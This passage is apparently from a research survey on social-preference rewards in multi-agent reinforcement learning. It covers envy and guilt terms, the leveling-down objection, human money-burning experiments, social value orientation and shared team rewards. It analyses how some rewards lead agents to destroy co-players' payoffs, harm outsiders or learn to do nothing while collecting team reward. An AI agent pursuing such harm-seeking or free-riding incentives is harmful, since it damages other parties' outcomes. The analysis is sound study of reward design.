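For example, suppose the agent has 4 points and the other has 10. Its utility is $4 - 5 \times 6 = -26$. If it gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, the scores become 3 and 7, and its utility rises to −17. Doing this twice more raises its utility to 1 and leaves each agent with 1 point, so their combined total falls from 14 points to 2. The agent then stops, because giving up another point would not reduce its envy.

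In Take apples, an agent loses nothing by pressing the button, so $c = 0$ and any positive $\alpha$ is enough. When destruction does use up the agent's own points, lowering $\alpha$ makes it less attractive but doesn't rule it out. The threshold rises from 2 at $\alpha = 1$ to 11 at $\alpha = 0.1$, still far below the 50 points that the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest destroys for each point spent. Larger groups raise the threshold, because each point an agent spends also puts it further behind the other leaders. With $N$ agents, $m$ of them ahead, the threshold is $m + (N-1)/\alpha$, ignoring guilt. For five agents and $\alpha = 5$, the threshold is 1.8 when one co-player is ahead and 4.8 when all four are.

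Envy is therefore conditional spite in the sense of Macé and colleagues, a negative weight on the other's payoff that applies only when the agent is behind. While it trails, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ accepts the same trades as a spiteful agent with a fixed weight of −1/2. Their behavior differs only once the gap has closed, when the envious agent stops reducing the other's payoff but the spiteful agent continues. Catching up by earning a point raises the envious agent's reward more than destroying one of the other's points. But when its own payoff is fixed, as in Take apples, only the other's loss can raise its reward.

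Like other conditional spite, this incentive is easy to miss in testing, because the envy penalty is close to zero when everyone in a group earns about the same, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Guilt gives an agent no reason to destroy what others have. An agent that is ahead has utility $(1-\beta)r_i + \beta r_j$, which falls if the other loses anything. In Give apples, any positive $\beta$ makes pressing the button worthwhile, at least until the two are level. In Dictate apples, sending an apple takes $1-\beta$ from the agent's utility and adds $\beta$, so sharing is worthwhile once $\beta$ exceeds 1/2. Destroying one of its own apples, with no benefit to the other, changes its utility by $\beta - 1$, which is a gain only if $\beta$ is above 1. Fehr and Schmidt assume that it is below 1. Reward traces weaken this safeguard because the penalty for a single apple accumulates over many steps.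 The strongly guilty agents that stopped eating in Cleanup were in effect reducing inequality by giving up their own reward.

### The leveling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that takes away everything extra the better-off have, and helps nobody, must be an improvement in one respect. Blinding the sighted must also be better in one way, even if their eyes are of no use to the blind. Many people think such changes are not better in any way, and conclude that inequality is not bad in itself.

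Egalitarians most often reply that they value welfare as well as equality, so they can accept that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect and still hold that it would be terrible overall. Larry Temkin challenges the objection's assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argues that if the wicked fare better than the good, that is bad even if a fairer distribution would benefit nobody. Andrew Mason defends a conditional view on which equality has value only when it benefits at least one person. Other egalitarians object only to inequality that arises from unjust treatment, so an undeserved natural advantage gives them no reason to level down.

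Parfit was drawn to an alternative he called the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, gaps between people don't matter in themselves, and a loss to the better-off is always bad, though less bad than the same loss to someone worse off.

The first reply helps show what is wrong with the Fehr–Schmidt reward. An impartial egalitarian might score an outcome for two people by their total payoff minus $\kappa$ times the gap between them. Destroying one unit of the richer person's payoff lowers the total by 1 and reduces the inequality penalty by $\kappa$, so leveling down makes the outcome worse whenever $\kappa$ is below 1. But a trailing envious agent's reward includes the richer agent's payoff only as part of the gap, so every point the richer agent loses raises that reward.

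### People who burn money

Designers took the envy term from a model of human behavior. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested whether people act on envy. They put 116 participants, mostly students, into anonymous groups of four. Each player first gambled with small sums over ten rounds. Two players in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received 130 units per round instead of 100, and then a gift of 500 units. All players could see these advantages on their screens. On average, the favored players then held about £11 and the others about £6.

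In the last stage, each player could erase ("burn") other players' money at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 percent of the amount erased, depending on the session. Each player decided once, and burning could not earn anyone money. Even so, 62.5 percent of players burned, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings.

Some of this burning looks like envy. Most burners, 81 percent of the poorer ones and 71 percent of the richer ones, destroyed at least as much of a richer player's money as of a poorer player's. Two other findings do not fit this explanation. The share of people who burned did not depend on the price, though more should have burned at lower prices if each person burned whenever the price fell below a personal threshold. The average amount burned did fall, from about 940 units at the three lower prices to 525 at the highest. Disadvantaged players also burned roughly one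 extra unit for each extra unit a co-player had received as a gift but targeted betting winnings much less, whereas an envy weight treats all points alike, however the leader got them.

Fear of attack may explain part of the burning. One favored player expected to be "fried" by the others and wrote, "So I fried them first." About 15 percent of the favored burners destroyed at least as much of the poorer players' money as of the other favored player's, and aversion to being behind cannot explain that. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports an experiment in which only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so a player whose decisions counted could not be burned by the others. Zizzo and Oswald describe the results as broadly consistent with their own, so fear of being burned is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

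People destroy much less when nobody has received an unfair gift and nobody expects an attack. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) reports 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, a player who would get 400 either way decided whether another player got 750 or 400, and 31 percent of the 26 participants chose 400. In another, the player could either take 200 and give the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. None of the 36 participants chose to leave both with nothing.

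That second choice destroys 4 points for each point given up, the same rate as at the highest price in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment. In a two-player game, an agent with an envy weight $\alpha$ above 1/3 would prefer it. An agent with $\alpha = 5$ would value the 800–200 split at −2,800 and the empty outcome at 0. In two other games, about half of the participants gave up 25 of their own 400 points to raise the other player's payoff from 400 to 750, the opposite of what envy predicts.

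Charness and Rabin argue that earlier experiments had confused inequality aversion with retaliation. In the ultimatum game, for instance, a player can destroy money to reduce inequality only after receiving a stingy offer. They propose a model in which a player gives the other's payoff a positive weight, larger when ahead than when behind, and lowers this weight if the other has behaved badly. They estimated the weight to be close to zero when the other player was ahead and had done nothing wrong.

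*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) tested leveling down with "envy games," in which a middle-income participant whose own payoff was fixed could reduce a poorer person's payoff in order to reduce a richer person's by more. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that participants will do this, but 70 percent chose the allocation that was best for both of the others. In a variant where that allocation cost participants 22 percent of their own payoff, 77 percent still chose it.

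Their participants were economics students, and Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that such students learn in their first semester to value efficiency. The three repeated another of the games, in which the person choosing always gets 4 and decides whether the other two get 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. Among students in Munich, 54 percent of non-economists chose the last option, the most equal and most wasteful, compared with 28 percent of economists. This seriously challenges any claim that people generally put efficiency first. But compared with the first option, the last gives one person 6 less and another 2 more, so the result is not evidence that non-economists would choose a loss that benefits nobody.

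These experiments suggest that people destroy others' money mainly when they think the others' advantage is undeserved or when they expect an attack. Only a minority seem to do it because of a gap alone, and hardly anyone does if they have to pay for it. A training reward that applies an envy weight of 5 to every gap makes agents much more willing to destroy than the people the model was meant to describe.

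### Rewards without the incentive

Several alternatives drop the envy term, replace it, or change what it compares. The table applies them to the earlier example, where the agent has 4 points and the other has 10. Each entry is the change in the reward the agent learns from.

| Reward | Pay 1 to destroy 3 | Destroy 6 for free |
|---|---|---|
| Envy, $\alpha = 5$ | +9 | +30 |
| Guilt without envy | −1 | 0 |
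| Lowest payoff only (maximin) | −1 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.2 on the other's payoff, 0.8 on own | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Sum of the logarithms of both payoffs | −0.64 | −0.92 |
| Envy over rescaled payoffs, $\alpha = 5$ | −0.5 | +1 |

The last row assumes that the agent's payoffs have ranged from 0 to 5 and the other's from 0 to 10.

**Guilt without envy.** An agent with only the guilt term never gains directly from another's loss. It is indifferent to destroying a leader's payoff when it loses nothing by doing so, which is why the second entry is zero. A small extrinsic benefit would therefore be enough to make it destroy that payoff. Removing envy also removes the fines that restrained overharvesting in Harvest.

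**Maximin and efficiency.** A maximin agent tries to raise the lowest payoff in the group. It too is indifferent to destroying a leader's payoff if the lowest payoff stays the same. Adding any positive weight on the group's total payoff makes the agent prefer not to destroy. Engelmann and Strobel find that a mix of concern for the total, concern for the lowest payoff and self-interest accounts for most of their data. A reward with this mix rises with every agent's payoff, so destruction that only lowers payoffs can never increase it.

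The full Charness–Rabin model is less safe because an agent puts less weight on a co-player's payoff when the co-player misbehaves. Suppose the weight is normally 0.2 and misbehavior lowers it by 0.7. The weight becomes −0.5, with 1.5 on the agent's own payoff, so the agent gains whenever it can destroy more than 3 of the co-player's points for each point it gives up. An envious agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ has the same threshold. In this model, destruction depends on a judgment that the co-player has done wrong, which matches vengeful spite as Macé and colleagues describe it. If the agent wrongly judges that a co-player misbehaved, it will punish an innocent one.

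**α-fair objectives.** Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the logarithmic objective from the earlier work on Cleanup. The α in the name measures fairness and has nothing to do with envy, so call it $q$ instead. All agents maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_i U_q(\nu + V_i), \qquad U_q(x) = \frac{x^{1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad U_1(x) = \ln x$$

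where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\nu$ is a positive constant that keeps the input above zero. At $q = 0$ the objective is the plain sum of returns, at $q = 1$ it is the sum of logarithms, and as $q$ grows it approaches maximin. An additional unit of return to an agent at level $x$ is worth $x^{-q}$, which is always positive but smaller for richer agents. This is close to Parfit's priority view, and it gives the same verdict on leveling down: a loss that helps nobody always lowers the objective.

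The protection weakens as $q$ rises. At $q = 5$, a small loss to an agent with 10 counts for only about 1/98 as much as an equal loss to an agent with 4. Destroying a rich agent's payoff could then be worthwhile, but only as a means to a poor agent's gain. That gain could be tiny, and might come from keeping the rich agent away from a shared patch of apples.

In Cleanup and Harvest, Xu and colleagues generally got more equal outcomes as they raised $q$ from 0.5 to 1.5, but training became unstable above 1 because the worst learners dominated the updates. The theory assumes positive rewards, as it does for the logarithmic version.

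An α-fair score can also be used to evaluate agents trained in other ways. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, report the mean, geometric mean and minimum of the agents' returns, which correspond to $q = 0$, $q = 1$ and very large $q$. They also report the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. Of the seven methods they compared in Harvest, inequity aversion had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.087, but its returns were poor. The Gini coefficient alone is not enough to distinguish leveling down from shared prosperity. In the earlier example, it falls from 0.21 to 0 when the pair goes from 4 and 10 points to 1 each.

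Kim and Sycara's own method changes the learning update rather than the reward. When an agent is behind the group average and its interests conflict with the group's, the method removes the part of the agent's update that would lower the average. If updates are small enough, the agent then cannot catch up by making the group worse off, even when harming others would earn it more reward. This resembles Mason's conditional view, since the method pursues equality only through changes that do not harm the group.

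To correct for unequal opportunities, Demir and colleagues keep envy but compare each agent's reward trace with its own past range. Their tests included agents trained with a penalty based on the ratio of others' rewards to their own. In their unequal version of Harvest, low and high earners fired the beam equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners to narrow the gap. With the correction, this difference disappeared. The corrected agents also did better in Coins, a two-player game in which a player loses points when the other takes its coins. With unequal rewards, both types learned to collect only their own coins.

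The correction changes the price of destruction but does not eliminate the incentive. Let $R_i$ be the range of the agent's own past trace and $R_j$ the range of the other's. Leaving aside how traces build up over time, a trailing agent gains by destroying when

$$\frac{d}{c} > \frac{R_j}{\alpha} + \frac{R_j}{R_i}$$

so destruction is less attractive when the other agent's rewards vary widely. With the ranges in the table, the threshold is 4 instead of 1.2. Free destruction still pays whenever the other is ahead on the rescaled measure, and Demir and colleagues did not test their agents in a game like Take apples.

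The ranges also depend on what each agent has experienced. An agent that has never had more than 2 points scores 1 on the rescaled measure when it reaches 2, the same as an agent that reaches its own maximum of 20. If the first agent had few points only because others kept it from the apples, the rescaled measure would still show no inequality between them.

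## Social value orientation: agents with a target split of reward

Social value orientation (SVO), a concept from social psychology, describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others, expressed as an angle. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents such angles to test whether a population with varied preferences does better than a uniform one. Later work uses the same name for a different reward. The two rewards treat many outcomes alike, but only one lets an agent gain by destroying what others have.

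### From the given matrix to the ring

SVO draws on interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. In this theory, the rules of a game fix a "given matrix" of payoffs, but each player acts on an "effective matrix," which revalues the same outcomes according to that player's preferences about who gets what.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. For an altruist, who counts only the other player's payoff, cooperating is worth 3 or 4 and defecting 0 or 1, depending on whether the other player cooperates or defects. For a competitor, who counts their own payoff minus the other player's, cooperating is worth 0 or −4 and defecting 4 or 0. Cooperation is therefore dominant for the altruist and defection for the competitor.

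Psychologists place these preferences on a ring by plotting a player's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other player's payoff on the vertical axis. Each direction from the center is a social value orientation.

| Angle | Orientation | What the player tries to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | The other's payoff |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of both payoffs |
| 0° | Individualistic | Own payoff |
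| −45° | Competitive | Own payoff minus the other's |
| −90° | Sadistic | The other's loss, whatever it costs |

At angles further around the ring, players would want to lower their own payoff. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) excludes those angles as abnormal.

An angle $\theta$ between −90° and 90° is equivalent to weighting the other's payoff by $w = \tan\theta$. The threshold of 1/3 for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to about 18°. Below about −18°, a player will give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. The lower half of the ring is therefore generalized spite in the sense of Macé and colleagues.

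Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, gave 56 people three questionnaires over three sessions. On average, the questionnaires classified 59 percent of respondents as prosocial, 35 percent as individualistic and 3 percent as competitive.

Some questionnaires may undercount competitors because of the questions they use. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, compared two questionnaires in a sample of 8,021 people and found fewer competitors with Murphy and colleagues' slider measure. Each of its six main items asks for a choice along a line between two splits, for example from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 85 each. A pure individualist and a pure competitor would both choose 100 and 50. They would also make the same choice as each other on three other items, so only two of the six can distinguish them.

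An older questionnaire, UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, has more pointed questions. One item offers a choice between gaining $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90, and gaining $13.00 while the other person loses $7.00. Only someone with a social value orientation angle below about −26° would prefer the second option.

In the same way, competitors can go undetected in a learning environment. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) measures SVO in encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, where negative angles never occur because neither side can benefit by reducing the other's reward.

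### Two rewards with one name

McKee and colleagues treat the angle as a target. At each step, an agent compares its own reward with the mean reward of its co-players, $\bar r_{-i}$, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

$$U_i = r_i - k\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec R)\bigr|, \qquad \theta(\vec R) = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}$$

Here $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the target angle, $\theta(\vec R)$ is the observed angle, and $k$ (the paper's $w$) sets the penalty's strength. The rewards in the comparison are smoothed over time, as in the inequity-averse agents of 2018.

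Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the angle to set weights instead:

$$\hat r_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

This reward is a projection of the two payoffs onto the agent's preferred direction. *Role Play* (2024) uses a similar reward, under which a 90° agent learns only from the other agents' average reward.

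The table compares the two for a 45° agent with one co-player, taking $k = 0.2$ and measuring angles in degrees.

| Own payoff, co-player's payoff | Observed angle | Target reward | Projection reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 45° | 10 | 14.1 |
| 4, 10 | 68.2° | −0.6 | 9.9 |
| 4, 4 | 45° | 4 | 5.7 |
| 1, 1 | 45° | 1 | 1.4 |

The observed angle ignores the size of the payoffs, so 1 point each meets a 45° target as well as 10 points each. If the agent has 4 points and the other has 10, destroying 6 of the other's points raises the target reward from −0.6 to 4. The agent also prefers 1 point each to 4 and 10. With angles in radians instead of degrees, the same $k$ gives a penalty of 0.08 instead of 4.6. The agent would then no longer give up 3 of its own points to reach equality, but it would still gain from destroying 6 of the other's points if it lost none of its own.

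An agent with the target reward gains directly from its co-players' losses whenever the observed angle is above its target. A 45° agent is above its target when it is behind, so this reward can cause leveling down just as envy does. A 0° agent is above its target whenever it and its co-players are earning anything. Its penalty disappears only when they earn nothing, so the reward gives a supposedly individualist agent an incentive to harm others. The incentive disappears only at 90°, provided payoffs are positive.

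Under the projection, an agent with an angle between 0° and 90° never benefits from harming others when the harm brings it no reward of its own, because its weight on their reward is zero or positive. It may still attack if its own reward from doing so is more than $\tan\theta$ times the average loss to its co-players.

Murphy and colleagues had already noted that earlier questionnaires did not distinguish between maximizing the joint payoff and minimizing the gap between payoffs, since both motives give angles near 45°. To separate them, they added nine items where the equal split lies inside the range of choices and the highest total lies at one end. At 45° with two players, the projection rewards agents for a higher joint payoff, while the target penalty depends only on how equal the payoffs are.

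### Populations of thirty

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five to play each episode. The two games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. Both include the fining beam.

All targets were between 0° and 90°, so no agent had a competitive or sadistic target. McKee and colleagues chose this range because it was closest to earlier work on reward sharing, though they noted that the rest of the ring also contains interesting preferences.

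For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose targets came from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the mean collective return and equality at the end of training. Equality ranges from 0, when one agent gets all the reward, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

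| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
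| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 0° populations began with heavy losses because agents fired the fining beam often. They soon learned to stop, but never learned to cooperate reliably. Firing loses the agent a point and brings no apples, so an agent can learn to stop whatever its target is. Fines also suit the 0° target badly, because a fine of 50 points usually pushes the others' mean reward far below zero, which moves the observed angle below 0°. A weapon that removed only what a rival had earned would suit that target much better, but neither game had one.

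Groups of uniformly altruistic agents earned a high total reward, but a few agents took most of it. The rest supported the group's harvest and received little from it, a pattern related to free-riding under shared reward. The target formula helps explain this. If one agent in a group of five eats every apple, the other four each observe an angle of 90°, which meets their target however few apples there are. If all five eat equally, each observes 45° and receives a penalty.

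Strong altruism had a similar effect in Wei and colleagues' two-player Cleanup experiments, which used a different reward. Lowering the weight on an agent's own return led the pair to clean more and divide the work more evenly, but at extremely low weights both the division of work and the equality of rewards collapsed.

### What diversity buys

McKee and colleagues conclude that populations with a mix of target reward splits do better than populations in which every agent has the same target. They compare median returns, which a few high-scoring agents cannot inflate. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 across mixed populations and 15.8 across uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2.

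These averages do not isolate the effect of diversity, because the two sets of populations also differ in their mean angles. At 45°, the only mean they share, mixed populations had a collective return of 764 in HarvestPatch, compared with 666 for uniform ones, a small difference given the mixed populations' standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, both kinds of population earned almost nothing. Mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned a striking 1,939, but there is no uniform 75° population to compare them with.

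A lower target could explain much of that result without any diversity. In the earlier example, one agent in a group of five eats everything. With a 90° target, the average distance from the target is then 18°, compared with 45° under equal shares, so the penalty strongly favors inequality. With a 75° target, the distances are 27° and 30°, so the penalty favors inequality only slightly.

McKee and colleagues chose the penalty strength, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, by testing only uniform altruists. Other targets might have done better with other strengths, which further complicates the comparison.

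Comparisons among the mixed populations give more direct but weaker evidence. In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread of targets had slightly higher median returns when the mean target was high. In Cleanup, the spread had no significant effect of this kind.

Agents trained with different target angles behaved differently. In one successful mixed population from each game, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, kept farther from others, cleaned more waste and went to clean while apples were still in view. They were still somewhat more selfish than their targets.

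Madhushani and colleagues also tested whether training with varied co-players prepares a newcomer to play with strangers. They trained agents with target angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in two-player games where agents gather "cooperate" or "defect" tokens before meeting. They then froze these agents and trained a selfish newcomer against them. Another newcomer trained against ordinary selfish agents. Both newcomers then played with unfamiliar co-players, including some that answered defection with defection.

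The games had the payoff structures of Stag Hunt, Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, but defecting guarantees 2. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2, but if both defect, both get 0. Madhushani and colleagues also used a five-player game, Externality Mushrooms, with an additional 90° agent. Scores run from 0 to 1, relative to the worst and best agents in each test.

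| Game | Newcomer trained with mixed orientations | Newcomer trained with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Diversity brought a small improvement in Stag hunt, where the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to exploit cooperators by defecting and to yield to defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected. The agents it trained with differed in angle, but they had learned to cooperate or defect unconditionally, so defecting never made any of them stop cooperating.

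On this evidence, mixing agents with different orientations mainly widens the range of behavior in training. That can teach a newcomer to tell partners apart, but it doesn't make the newcomer cooperative, and its effect on a group's total reward remains unproven.

The mushroom game is also a rare test of angles below 0°. Red mushrooms reward whoever eats them, green ones reward everyone, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of 25 percent. Agents with "low (or negative)" angles ate even the orange ones.

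A −15° agent can have a direct reason to do this. Its weight on the others' mean is about −0.27, so doing this is worth the 0.1 loss if it deprives co-players of about one and a half red mushrooms, ignoring the 15 steps the eater then spends frozen. Six red mushrooms on the map would be enough on average, if co-players would otherwise have eaten them. A 0° agent has no such reason. Because Madhushani and colleagues describe low and negative angles together, their result shows harm-seeking behavior but doesn't establish that the competitive weight caused all of it.

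### Orientation with people and language models

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents at 0° and 45° in Coins and then had them play with people. The 0° agents took the other player's coins, which costs that player points, while the 45° agents learned to leave them alone. Across three studies with 501 participants, people rated the 45° agents as warmer, and perceived warmth predicted which agents they wanted to play with again. Some participants also took advantage of the 45° agents, and one wrote that an agent's caution "made them seem easy to pick on." These agents had trained only in self-play, so they had never played against anyone who would exploit them.

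Researchers now assign orientations to language models through prompts. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), models played Port of Mars, a game in which players must keep a shared habitat working. In trades, models with low angles asked for more than they offered far more often than models with high angles did. The high-angle models also spent more on the shared habitat. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) includes the competitive range, assigning leaders angles as low as −45°.

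Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models in the Centipede Game. On each turn, a player either takes 75 percent of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes to the other player. When the prompt included a real person's answers to the slider questionnaire, higher angles generally made models less likely to take. The one exception was the last turn of a version where a final pass leaves both players with nothing. Including these answers reduced the average error in predicting human choices by 25 percent in that version, and by 36 percent in one that ends with an even split.

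Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the questionnaire without assigning a profile. The answers shifted with the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing for itself and prosocial when predicting a participant's choice. On average, the models' answers had no detectable relationship to how they played the Centipede Game. A prompt can therefore make a model act out an orientation, but the questionnaire does not reveal a preference that would still guide the model under a different prompt.

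## Shared team reward and the agents it leaves out

An agent with a social value orientation of 45° weights a co-player's reward as heavily as its own. Training on collective return extends this to a whole group: every agent receives the group's total or average reward, whoever earned it. Many designers use a mixture instead:

$$u_i = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar r$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share that members pool. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the average by 1, so cooperation is dominant when $\tau$ exceeds 1/2. At $\tau = 1$, no member can gain by taking from another. Members can still gain by taking from agents outside the group, because those agents' rewards do not appear in the formula.

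### Stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested shared reward in games where cooperation is risky but requires no sacrifice. In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. Foraging gives a safe reward, hunting together gives a larger one, and hunting alone gives the smallest. A player whose partner hunts does best by hunting too, so the obstacle to cooperation is fear that the partner will forage, not greed.

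In their simplest version, joint hunting pays each player 2, foraging pays 1, and a lone hunter gets an amount that they varied. Suppose it is −2. A selfish player who expects the partner to hunt with probability $p$ gets $2p - 2(1-p)$ on average from hunting, which beats the safe 1 only if $p$ is above 3/4. If both players start with less trust than that, both forage, each sees the other forage, and their trust falls further. A prosocial agent instead maximizes

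$$U_i = (1-\phi)\,R_i + \phi\,R_j$$

where $\phi$ is its level of prosociality. At $\phi = 1/2$, the level in their experiments, a lone hunt is worth −0.5 to both players, including the one who stayed home. The required trust drops to 3/8.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's $\phi$ enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If $\phi$ is high enough in just one player, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome. With the payoffs above, $\phi = 1/2$ makes joint hunting more likely, but guaranteeing it requires $\phi = 1$, which means the agent ignores its own reward.

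Pairs with one prosocial agent learned to hunt together almost as often as pairs with two. This partly answers Willis and colleagues' objection that a self-interested agent has no reason to adopt an intrinsic reward. In a stag hunt, a developer who controls one agent and cares only about its payoff may still increase that payoff by making the agent prosocial.

The advantage depends on how agents discover cooperation. In a grid-world stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so during early random play that agent tends to meet it alone and learns to avoid it. Making one agent prosocial made little difference there. It helped more in a plant-gathering game where a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it and a mature one gives 2 points to both players. If one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait as well.

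Making agents prosocial was less effective in larger groups. Among five agents in a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but making one agent prosocial had little effect when all five were connected to one another. In a "weak-link" game, each of five players loses reward for its own effort and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Players coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial and the multiple was high.

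Peysakhovich and Lerer also list three drawbacks. A selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, an agent whose partner won't adapt does better by playing selfishly, and the reward gets noisier as the group grows.

### Unclear credit and lazy agents

Suppose five agents each receive the group's average reward, and their individual rewards vary independently and by the same amount. Four fifths of the variation in each agent's learning signal comes from what the other four did. Du and colleagues note that if one agent does something useful while a teammate gets in the way, a single shared reward cannot show which of them earned it.

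Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two failures that result from a shared team reward. When each agent learns on its own, using the team's reward, it receives spurious signals because the actions of a teammate it can't see may have produced the reward. When a single learner controls all the agents, it can produce a "lazy agent." Once one agent has a useful policy, a second agent's experiments tend to disrupt that policy and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. In their example of a two-player soccer team that learns from goals scored, the weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots usually lead to worse results than the stronger player's.

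A lazy agent may look harmless, but its record shows only that it never learned to do much.

Their remedy is to learn how much each agent contributes. The network approximates the team's expected return as a sum,

$$Q \approx \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far and $a_i$ is its action. Training adjusts all the terms together to fit the team's reward. Afterwards each agent can act alone, because choosing the action with the highest $\tilde Q_i$ also maximizes the sum.

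Sunehag and colleagues tested this on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of each method. In Fetch, the team scores 3 when either agent picks up an item and 5 when it delivers one. Value decomposition clearly beat both separate learning and central control, and the learned terms mostly matched each agent's own pickups and deliveries. But when Fetch had only one narrow corridor, decomposition alone still produced lazy agents. The agents learned that task perfectly once they shared network weights and each received a label for its role. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reviews later methods, such as QMIX and QTRAN, that also split a team's value among its members. QMIX allows combinations more complex than a sum.

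A simpler remedy is to pool rewards less. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) compares 21 mixtures of an agent's own reward, its team's reward and the whole population's reward in Cleanup. Agents earned the most when they put a little weight on their own reward and a lot on the population's, or when they put most weight on their team's. Both mixtures did better than full sharing across the population, and purely selfish agents earned the least. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) keeps the same arrangement of six agents in three teams of two, but lets agents adjust their mixtures during training. Cleanup is a favorable case for weighting the team's reward, because when one team cleans the water, apples grow for all three teams.

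Developers now train teams of language models on shared rewards too. In *s³* (2026), the team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the correct answer, and every member's reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \text{fraction of token allowance used}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A team that succeeds on half its allowance gets 0.875. The paper avoids summing the agents' successes because a sum would make a larger team worth more merely for being larger. It avoids averaging because that would reward agents for solving the problem separately and then arguing toward a consensus. An agent that contributes nothing still receives the full team reward, and by staying silent it even saves tokens. Effects on anyone outside the team have a weight of zero.

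### Who counts in the sum

Let $G$ be the set of insiders. A team reward that also covers outsiders is

$$u = \sum_{j\in G} r_j + w_{\text{out}} \sum_{k\notin G} r_k$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the weight on each outsider's reward. At $w_{\text{out}} = 1$ everyone counts equally, and at zero outsiders do not count. A negative weight makes their losses valuable to the team. Full sharing among insiders is compatible with any of these.

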